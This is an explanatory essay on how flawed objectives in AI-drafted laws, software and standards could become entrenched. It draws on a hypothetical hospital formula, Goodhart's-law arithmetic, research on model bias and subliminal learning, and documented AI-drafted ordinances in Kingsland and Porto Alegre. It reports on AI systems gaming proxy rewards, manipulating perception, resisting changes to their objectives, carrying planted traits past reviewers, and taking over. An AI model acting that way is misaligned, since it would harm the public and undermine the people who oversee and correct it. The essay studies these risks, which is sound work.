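# How flawed AI objectives could become entrenched in laws, code and standards while humans remain in charge

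## The scenario and the argument for it

Governments, companies and standards bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help draft laws, write software, and set technical standards and working procedures. One worry in AI safety is that some of this work will contain subtly wrong objectives, that nobody will notice in time, and that so much will come to depend on the results that people never remove them. In this scenario, legislatures, ministries and engineers would keep all their legal rights, and no AI would seize power. They could correct the flawed text at any time but would not do so, and the flaws would continue to affect people's lives indefinitely.

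### A hospital funding formula

Suppose a health ministry wants patients to get timely care and asks an AI system to draft a formula for dividing the national hospital budget. The draft gives each hospital a base sum plus a bonus that grows as its waiting times shrink, measured from a doctor's referral to the patient's first appointment. Officials test the draft on last year's figures and find nothing odd, and the legislature adopts it. To earn the bonus, hospitals offer short first appointments quickly and move staff out of the slower work that follows. Reported waits fall every year. People with complicated illnesses now wait longer for their operations, but the formula doesn't measure those waits.

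Waiting time is a *proxy* here, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The formula's *embedded objective* is what it actually rewards, which is quick first appointments, whatever purpose the ministry wrote into the preamble.

Meanwhile, other people build on the formula. Software firms write its appointment categories into every hospital's billing system. Insurers sign contracts that price treatments as multiples of its rates. The ministry ties its staffing rules to the same categories, so a hospital's quota of nurses depends on its count of first appointments. Ten years later, researchers show that seriously ill patients are doing worse. By then the *coupling* is tight, meaning that changing one part forces changes in the others. The *switching cost* is everything people would have to spend or give up to replace the arrangement. It includes new software in every hospital, thousands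 of renegotiated contracts and a year or two in which no hospital knows what it will earn.

The formula has become hard to change because other things depend on it, a condition called *entrenchment*. This has little to do with the formula's merits. If the ministry had begun with a formula based on patients' recovery, firms and insurers would have built on that one, and it would now be just as hard to remove. This is an example of *path dependence*, in which today's outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present merits.

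The health minister still has *formal authority* over the formula, the legal right to decide, and can abolish it with a signature. *Real authority*, effective control over the decision, tends to lie with whoever has the relevant information. Here, those are the software vendors, a few analysts and the AI system that the ministry consults about its own rules. The minister asks what repeal would involve, hears that it would take four years and might bankrupt some hospitals, and orders a small adjustment instead. The formula has by now lost much of its *reversibility*, because nobody can undo it without more delay and harm than patients and hospitals could bear.

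Parts of this scenario have real counterparts. In *The Anatomy of Physician Payments*, Clemens, Gottlieb and Molnár analyzed 91 million claims, worth $7.8 billion, from one large American private insurer. They estimated that the insurer benchmarked 75 percent of services, and 55 percent of spending, to the relative prices of Medicare, the public program that mainly insures older Americans. So private contracts do build on a public formula. But the insurer followed Medicare less for the kinds of treatment where Medicare's prices differed most from actual costs, which suggests that dependence can weaken where a formula is most wrong.

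NHS England also pays hospitals to shorten waiting lists. Parallel Parliament's *Surgery* (2026) reports that the British health minister Karin Smyth confirmed in March 2026 that hospitals receive £33 for each additional "clock stop", the event that ends a patient's recorded wait. The money supports "validation", which means checking the lists for people who no longer need treatment. According to Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*, The Times reported that a fall of 86,000 in the waiting list came only from removing people this way, and the health department called this untrue. Questions about the payment reached Parliament within a year of the scheme's start, whereas the ministry in the scenario heard none for ten years.

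### Five premises

The general argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems write much of a society's law, code, standards and procedures.
2. Some of this work carries an embedded objective that departs from what people want, and reviewers miss the departure.
3. People build other things on the flawed work until removing it is costly.
4. Those with the legal power to change it leave it in place.
5. They do so for long enough that the flaw counts as permanent.

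The conclusion depends on all five. If, for illustration, each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of about one in three. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for any route to catastrophe, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path.

Much of the list describes ordinary bad policy. Human drafters have always written rules that reward the wrong thing, reviewers have passed them, and industries have grown up around them. AI adds more of these rules, and perhaps flaws that reviewers are worse at seeing. It may also make the rules more rigid. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that values written into governing systems would stay fixed while people's moral views changed, so an objective that suited everyone when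 it was drafted could later become wrong.

A flawed law becomes a lasting catastrophe only if people with the power to repair the flaw keep declining to use it indefinitely, through changes of government, public anger and new technology. This is a strong form of premises 4 and 5. Sienicki and Sienicki draw a similar line. Their definition of permanent disempowerment requires that humanity lose both its meaningful influence over civilization's course and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation alone does not meet that definition, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for what they have delegated, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

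Even a permanent hospital formula would not be a catastrophe, because a country could live forever with a mediocre way of paying hospitals. The argument therefore also depends on an assumption about scale, that either the flawed objective governs something very important or a great many smaller flaws add up.

The permanent condition is usually called *lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having any real probability. Human extinction is one of its examples. Entrenchment differs in that it concerns how difficult a change is now, rather than the spread of possible futures. The hospital formula is entrenched by year ten, but it would be locked in only if ministries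 went on paying hospitals that way in almost every likely future.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) considers this the best definition available but finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a state that society cannot leave. In some of the central cases, people in power could change course but never choose to, like the minister who keeps the formula. There is also no sharp boundary between lock-in and weaker path dependence, since nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable". MacAskill therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which requires an effect to last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan. A funding formula that survived for eighty years would harm several generations but fall far short of that standard.

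### Where the argument comes from

The main source is *What failure looks like*, a March 2019 blog post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Part I starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but has no quick score to learn from if the aim is instead to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote. Machine learning searches through huge numbers of strategies for ones that score well, so it speeds up the pursuit of easily measured goals far more than of hard-to-measure goals.

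Christiano argues that people will then use proxies, and that the proxies will stop matching what they stood for. Police forces that aim for fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Legislation designed to seem to solve problems ends up weakening people's ability to see them. For a while, people notice and correct the proxies. As the whole system grows more complex, the corrections become too hard for human reasoning and are left to automated trial and error, which again pursues something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a whimper".

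His systems keep optimizing, so they keep finding new ways to satisfy the score. A funding formula is a fixed text, and the hospitals look for ways to satisfy it. This makes the hospital case easier to believe. It is also easier to repair, because the formula doesn't adapt in response when officials amend it.

Christiano's post left unclear why nobody would correct course in time. Sam Clarke took up that gap in September 2020, in a post labelled a best guess after about 70 hours of work. Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) describes five mechanisms, and most of them fit the hospital formula easily:

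- Collective action: each actor gains in the short run by pursuing the proxy and loses influence by abstaining. A hospital that ignored the bonus would lose money to its neighbours.
- Regulatory capture: those who profit resist repair. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019. Billing firms would have a similar motive.
- Genuine ambiguity: the measured figures all improve, so defenders of the arrangement have charts, and critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
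- Dependency and deskilling: stopping would do grave damage, and people no longer learn the skills they would need to take over. Clarke compares electricity. If a study found that its use would make the distant future worse, people would look for modifications and try to rebut the study, but they would hardly give electricity up.
- Opposition by the AI systems, which may manipulate what people perceive or resist attempts to change their objectives.

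In Clarke's account, collective action problems, capture and ambiguity delay a correction, while dependency and opposition could make the delay permanent. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gave those last two the same priority in a comment on the post. If no AI seizes power, outright resistance by the machines is absent, but a milder form of opposition can remain. Clarke imagines an AI police service with no long-term plans that minimizes each day's complaints by protecting people better if they do not complain. Without such opposition, the claim of permanence rests almost entirely on dependency, and Carl Shulman objected in a comment on Christiano's post that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse much of the damage.

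Clarke's historical precedents support the scenario to different degrees. Farming arguably made human life worse on average for thousands of years, and communities could not go back because they had grown too large to live by hunting and gathering and had lost many of the skills. This is a case of dependency without a conqueror, though competition from larger farming societies was also a major cause. The Māori loss of control over New Zealand in the nineteenth century began with trade that benefited both sides but ended in confiscation and war, so it is a poor model for a world where nobody takes power by force. Climate change illustrates the delaying mechanisms well, but its damage is irreversible because of physics. Clarke calls the precedents "far from decisive evidence". On severity, the post leaves open outcomes ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's that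 still falls short of what it could have been.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended this line of thought to law and the state. They argue that governments serve people tolerably well partly because citizens vote and partly because states need their citizens' taxes, labor and cooperation, which officials and soldiers can withhold by refusing orders. If AI systems take over that work, governments would depend less on people, and only voting would still press them to serve citizens. Politicians would still "ostensibly make the decisions", but would turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A person reviewing a government decision might need more AI to understand it. In the extreme version, AI systems draft and interpret rules in forms that suit machines, and citizens cannot navigate the law without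 AI assistance. Kulveit and colleagues infer all this from incentives such as cheaper administration and rivalry between states, not from a record of AI-drafted statutes.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also reflect on what is happening to them, and people organize and fight back. In the hospital case, patients' groups and doctors would have strong reason to campaign, which counts against the premise that officials leave the flaw alone. The objection is weaker when a flaw is hard to see, since few people mobilize against a harm that no statistic records.

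### Takeover, tyranny and economic displacement

Under entrenchment, people can still order a system to stop and be obeyed. When the health minister repeals the formula, the repeal takes effect, though there are bills to pay. In the AI takeover described in Part II of Christiano's post, AI systems have come to seek influence for its own sake, and military leaders might find their commands ignored. Treating entrenchment as a lasting state departs from Christiano's forecast. In the comments, he agreed with Shulman that if alignment failed, a takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year.

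The EA Forum's entry on dystopia summarizes a typology by the philosopher Toby Ord, which separates "enforced" dystopias, which only some of the people living in them want, from "undesired" ones, which nobody wants and which persist because no individual gains by deviating. A ruling group that used AI to fix its own values in place would create an enforced dystopia, which it would want and defend. Institutions run by artificial general intelligence, the main subject of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, would give the group the means to do this. Entrenched flaws in AI objectives resemble the undesired kind, but rarely fit it completely, because some insurer or software firm will usually profit from them.

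Kulveit and colleagues also describe a broader loss of human influence over the economy. Labor has received about 60 percent of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that output, so the economy depends largely on what people can do and what they want. If AI replaced human labor, people would lose much of this influence even if no statute contained a mistake. By contrast, a bad hospital formula could become entrenched in a country with full employment. The narrower argument about flawed texts therefore assumes less about the economy, but anyone making it must explain why workers, taxpayers and voters would not use the leverage they still have.

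## How a law, program or standard can carry a wrong objective

The second premise, that reviewers miss a wrong objective in AI-drafted work, assumes that a text can have an objective. Here "objective" means only how a text affects behavior, since statutes and programs have no intentions. An analyst can find a funding formula's objective by comparing how much money it gives two hospitals that behave differently.

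This comparison requires no knowledge of what the drafter was thinking, which helps when the drafter is a language model, an AI system that writes text. The comparison may also reveal no objective. For example, a law that pays every hospital the same sum, whatever it does, only rewards an institution for being a hospital.

### Where the objective sits

The wording that matters often looks like technical detail.

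- **Definitions.** The hospital formula goes wrong here, by ending "waiting time" at the first appointment.
- **Thresholds.** A bonus for each patient seen within 18 weeks gives a hospital reason to see someone in week 17 before someone who has already waited 19.
- **Defaults.** A setting that applies unless someone changes it decides the outcome for everyone who never looks.
- **Weights.** If a purchasing score gives 70 points for price and 30 for safety, a bidder can lose 20 points on safety and still win by gaining 21 on price.
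- **Loss functions.** In machine learning, this is the number that training makes as small as possible. A reward function is its mirror image. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) recalls a program whose reward in a racing video game was slightly wrong. It earned a high score without completing the course.

### Hard cases

A drafting error can create an objective when it rewards people for acting differently. If a statute refers to a section that does not exist, the statute is broken, but nobody gains by changing their behavior. If a misprint turns a 14-day limit on hospital waits into 14 months, hospitals can save money by making patients wait, which nobody intended the law to reward. Careful review can miss drafting errors. For *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put more than a thousand test questions through several stages of expert review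 and edited 93 percent of those they approved. One still had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)", which they found while examining the questions that nearly all the AI models had failed.

A deliberate compromise does not meet the second premise, because nobody overlooked anything. Suppose the legislature adds a payment per hospital bed to win the votes of rural members. The formula then rewards keeping beds, which its preamble never mentions, but the people who passed it knew that. The compromise can come to meet the premise over time, since officials thirty years later may defend the payment as medical policy, having never heard of the bargain.

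A rule can also start out right and become wrong as circumstances change. Stopping the clock at the first appointment made sense if first appointments were once the bottleneck. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a related problem mathematically. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that keeps a running average of that person's past values and pulls the person back toward it. Meanwhile, the values that suit the person's circumstances drift. When the pull is strong and the average updates slowly, people's values fall behind their circumstances. People also fail to notice, because in the model they trust an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of date. The paper assumes the pull toward the past rather than finding evidence for it, and the model concerns personal assistants. A statute is more extreme in one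 respect, because its text does not change at all until somebody amends it.

### Goodhart's law in numbers

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 draft formulas and officials adopt the one with the highest test score. Each draft's score is its true value, meaning how well it would serve patients, plus an error. Assume the true value and the error are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

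Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winning draft's score. Of its 4.6 points, 2.3 are true value and the rest is error that happened to raise the score. The officials have still done well, since an average draft is worth 0, but they would have got 3.24 if they could have seen true value directly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same setup to prove that the effect of more extreme selection depends on the tails of the error, or how often very large errors occur. When errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value fades among the top scorers. In the example, it is 0.71 across all drafts but only about 0.25 within the top thousandth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure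 further becomes useless.

In the strong form, pushing further does harm. This can happen when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* explains that when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme. The last column below replaces the normal errors with errors from the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, and keeps everything else the same.

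| Drafts compared | Winning score, normal errors | True value of winner, normal errors | True value of winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | less than 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | almost 0 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts typically scores in the hundreds but is worth about as much as a draft picked at random. Officials would do better to compare ten. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimizing the proxy remains useful when true value has the heavier tail. Which case fits legislation is an open question, but loopholes are a plausible source of heavy-tailed errors, because one clause can greatly improve the test figures without helping patients.

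The researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and both *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarize them. The arithmetic above is the *regressional* variant, in which proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In the *extremal* variant, selection leads outside the range where the correlation held. Shorter waits may go with better care at ordinary hospitals, but not at one that has cut first appointments to three minutes. In the *causal* variant, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system that selects for length gets longer answers but not better ones. In the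 *adversarial* variant, someone games the proxy, as when a hospital starts counting a phone call as an appointment.

Regressional error is the easiest to handle. Officials who know how noisy their scores are can discount them, by half in the example. Discounting does not work for a hospital that changes its behavior once money depends on the scores. The ministry in the scenario could not have found this problem in its test, because it used last year's figures, from before hospitals had any reason to game the formula.

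### What a model adds without being asked

Wrong objectives can come from the people who give the instructions, from the AI model, or from someone who plants them. The ministry asked for timely care and accepted waiting time as the measure, so the AI system may have done just what its users requested, and a more accurate model might not have helped. Better models would matter more if the model itself leaned toward the wrong objective, and there is some experimental evidence of such leanings.

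*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports the closest experiment to drafting. It asked Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, to improve human-written posts on several contested topics, including 400 about feminism, and compared each post's stance before and after. The edits shifted the posts' stance on every topic, toward the "in favor" side on all except atheism. Models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to introduce a bias against it when editing, so an official could not learn which way a model's edits lean by asking for its views. On abortion, the shift weakened and even reversed when the prompt began with more conservative text.

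AI systems may also be poor judges of AI drafts. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models describe the same items. The models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the product text, models picked it 89 percent of the time and human judges picked it 36 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78 against 61 percent) and films (70 against 58 percent). There were only 13 human judges, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact sizes of these gaps are not very reliable.

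Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt these results from 21,828 valid trials and confirmed the main finding. He then checked whether each model favored its own writing over that of other models. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which chance could explain, and a preference of five points or more would very probably have shown up in the data. If this holds for newer models and for legal text, a ministry can't avoid the bias by having one company's model review a draft written by another's.

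A model can also pass its preferences on to another model. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes says it is the cat, even though an inspection of its training data would find no mention of cats.

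Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. It disappeared when they trained the whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on and takes less computing power. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. In one setup, wolves appeared in 50 percent of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training and in 13 percent when there was none, compared with 9 percent before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the transfer weaker between different model families.

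Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the number training ten times in a row, each time with a fresh copy of the same base model. A fondness for owls appeared in 55.6 percent of answers after the first step and 21.1 percent after the tenth. With the usual system prompt removed, the last students never mentioned owls, although measurements inside the network still detected the trait. A reviewer who tested only what these models wrote under that condition would have passed them. However, Vo and colleagues followed only three chains, and chose two of them because the teacher models in those chains produced plenty of usable numbers. None of these experiments tested whether a trait like a favorite animal can pass from a model into the clauses of a statute.

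### Planted objectives

Someone, perhaps a supplier, a foreign agency or an employee of the developer, could also plant an objective on purpose. One way is through the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested a method that searches 740,000 ordinary comparisons between two answers for the 25,000 that would most encourage a chosen trait. The selected examples look unrelated to the trait, but training on them made models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. Unlike the number sequences, such data also works on student models that differ from the teacher.

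The other route is through the people who use the model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to argue one side. Its suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

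Mor Naaman, who co-wrote that study, published a larger follow-up with colleagues in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, some of them with biased AI suggestions. Those who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point toward the suggested view on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped", even though the team had warned participants before and after.

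In both studies the researchers chose the bias, so the results show how well a leaning spreads, not whether models have one. They are still relevant to the claim that reviewers miss the departure, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely reason. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected which ideas they saw. An official could likewise approve a draft because they agree with every clause, without noticing that one is missing. The effect may be weaker for officials who draft for a living, since they may hold firmer views than volunteers in an online study and other people will read their drafts.

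### Human drafters and shared models

Human drafters and lobbyists also write bad objectives into law, so one can fairly object that AI drafting changes nothing essential. The usual reply is that human errors vary from place to place, while a few widely used models would repeat the same error everywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized this idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user separately and still leave society worse off, because its failures coincide. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) extends the argument to courts and other legal institutions.

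The reply depends first on different companies' models making different mistakes, which they largely don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. So better models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more widely shared.

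Manrique and colleagues found the same pattern in law. They tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, without internet access. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting often failed to select its answer.

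However, human errors are less independent than the reply assumes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But the models went wrong on much the same subjects as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed, although this comparison covers only five subject categories. If the match is real, the models took over human biases and added few of their own, but individual differences no longer cancel out. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to expert forecasters, although the test could easily have missed a small effect.

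The reply also holds only if the shared errors survive into finished work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many programs set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out to 91.9 percent by May 2026. Variable names and routine data handling also grew more alike, but the overall approaches to the problems did not.

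Burtch argues that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the AI, so only those leftover choices converge. This supports a limited version of the reply. A minister will specify the policy, but may well let the model define a waiting time, set the cut-off date or choose the default category, and those choices often contain the embedded objectives. Kaggle also rewards contestants for being different, an incentive legislatures rarely have.

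*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a single shared algorithm raises the risk that the same people lose out everywhere, and finds that considerations of personal agency count both for and against uniformity. Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring suggests that using a variety of models offers limited protection against being rejected everywhere. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model, and about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent would have got none.

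When laws or standards in many places share an error, more people have a chance to notice it. But they can't notice it in one of the common ways, by comparing themselves with a neighbor who does things differently. If every country's formula measures waiting time only until the first appointment, no country has figures on what happens when waiting time is measured until treatment.

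## Laws and official policy drafted with AI

The argument's first premise concerns how much AI systems write, but nobody has a good count of how much law they write. Few officials volunteer that a chatbot wrote their text, and most of what outsiders know comes from reporters who asked for records. The best-documented case is a small city in the US state of Georgia, where ChatGPT wrote much of the new local law for about two years.

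### How much official text AI writes

Surveys of AI use at work cover far more than drafting. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) cites Gallup's figure that more than 40 percent of US public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28 percent in the second quarter of 2024. Two public broadcasters asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington state for their ChatGPT logs. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes most of the logs as mundane, with city staff debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarizing meeting notes and softening the tone of emails.

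Even in work closer to lawmaking, officials often use AI to read text rather than write it. ProPublica notes that US federal agencies have used AI to sort public comments. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that Virginia's governor ordered state agencies in July 2025 to scan their existing regulations with a tool from the company Vulcan Technologies, aiming to cut regulation by a third. Members of the US Congress have discussed AI summaries of bills with the Congressional Research Service, their in-house research staff. Speaking for the service at a hearing of the Committee on House Administration, Karen Donfried advised them to ask its researchers first and said she was "not confident in the accuracy" of AI analysis. A bad summary can mislead legislators when they vote, but it doesn't add text to the law.

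The Transportation Department, whose rules cover airplane and gas pipeline safety, has the most ambitious plan on record in the United States for drafting regulations with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that a presenter had told more than 100 of the department's employees that Google's Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. In a live demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one staff member recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

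By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, but it was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check it for a flawed objective. The clearest warning sign was in Zerzan's instructions to colleagues, which included "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone", according to meeting notes. A department that values the number of its rules above their quality has chosen a poor proxy for good regulation before AI drafts anything. The plan may also have been partly publicity. Two of the administration's technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

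Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an AI-written law in November 2023. Councilman Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a law that would stop the water department from charging owners to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT wrote the text in about 15 seconds, according to the South China Morning Post. Jeantet and Savarese (2023) report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer* that Rosário presented it without changing anything or telling his colleagues where it came from. The council approved it unanimously and the mayor signed it. The main rule was the one Rosário wanted, but the text also included some of the AI's own suggestions, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

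### Kingsland, Georgia

In the fall of 2026 the reporter Steven Hsieh, writing for Transformer, sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions that officials had used in making laws. Some refused, many were still searching when Hsieh published, and a few sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, sent a complete export of 1,974 sessions from a free ChatGPT account, dating from November 2023 to September 2026. Kingsland has about 20,000 residents, and Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer or a grant writer.

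On December 23, 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT the data center rules proposed by DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta. He asked for a version for Kingsland and had a draft in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the final document, including its standards for water and noise. The city council passed it 3–0 in March. Before the vote, one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had done it.

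Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes several problems with the ordinance. The ordinance confined data centers of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial zone. The city had not held a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, although Spell says one may not have been necessary. The ordinance also let the city manager waive its requirement for closed-loop cooling, in which a data center recirculates its water.

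The missing zone is a drafting error that ChatGPT may have copied. DeKalb County's own draft (2025) listed two industrial districts, "Light Industrial" and "Industrial". The error changed little, because developers could still apply to build in Kingsland's light industrial zone. The waiver could matter more because it rewards lobbying. A developer who wants to use more water can try to persuade one official instead of meeting the standard. That incentive is an embedded objective, though human drafters often write clauses like this too.

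Most of the rest consisted of copied policy choices. Kingsland adopted its version within three months. DeKalb's commissioners considered their rules for about a year, then unanimously rejected them in June 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

An ordinance on backflow (water running the wrong way through pipes) shows more clearly how a model can add rules that nobody set out to make. Guillaud (2026), in *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?*, summarizes the drafting session, which lasted about three minutes in October 2025. Spell asked ChatGPT for a draft. Its reply ended with an offer to expand the draft into a full ordinance, and he answered "yes" 40 seconds later. It then offered a resolution setting fees and inspection schedules, and a guide for staff and customers, and he said yes to both.

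The city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. It included a $25 annual registration fee, which the water superintendent later told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. The superintendent also did not recognize another fee, according to *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026).

Those offers came from a change to ChatGPT. From April 2025, more than half of its replies to Spell ended by proposing a next step. He didn't always accept, but when he did, a request for one text could grow into a set of regulations. So a company's design of its chatbot probably affected how many rules this city has. When Hsieh asked about some wording in another resolution, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT where it came from.

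Some texts received even less attention. ChatGPT wrote an anti-discrimination policy from a single prompt, and the council passed it four days later with only the contact details changed, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Hsieh showed an ordinance on tiny houses to a planning official from another county, who found many of its provisions vague. It set a minimum distance from the nearest house but didn't make clear whether to measure to the building or the property line. ChatGPT also wrote rules on zoning exceptions, employee benefits and the city manager's own powers.

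Spell's defense is that people review every ordinance, and that the city uses a text as written only when it needs no changes. The export records only what Spell typed and the responses, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone read the drafts. But the nonexistent zone and the mistaken fee both got through review.

### The lawyers who draft for the US House

The US House of Representatives has a much stronger filter in its Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into the text of bills. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) recounts a Politico investigation for which Owen Dahlkamp interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. Congressional staff and outside groups now write bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and the office has to repair them. One person who had advised the office on the technology told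 Politico that repairing these drafts takes longer than writing a bill from scratch.

That claim is one anonymous person's judgment, unsupported by time records, but it is plausible. A lawyer who receives a finished-looking bill instead of a member's request doesn't start out knowing what the bill is for, and must first work out what each clause was meant to do and whether anyone wanted it.

The office was busy before many AI drafts arrived. Warren Burke, who heads it, testified in March 2026 that it had prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the Congress that sat in 2023 and 2024. Members introduced 10,564 bills, just over a third of the number prepared. With the office's current 78 attorneys, the work would come to about 390 bills and 275 amendments each over two years. The office is small for this workload. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, asked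 for $18.4 million to run it for a year.

Burke's testimony also showed that the attorneys' average experience had fallen by 22 percent since the Congress of 2019 and 2020, and that 58 percent of them had served less than ten years. Hiring alone could explain the drop, even if no veterans are leaving, because the number of attorneys rose by 59 percent over the same period and newcomers lower the average. Still, a less experienced lawyer is more likely to miss a subtle problem in a fluent draft.

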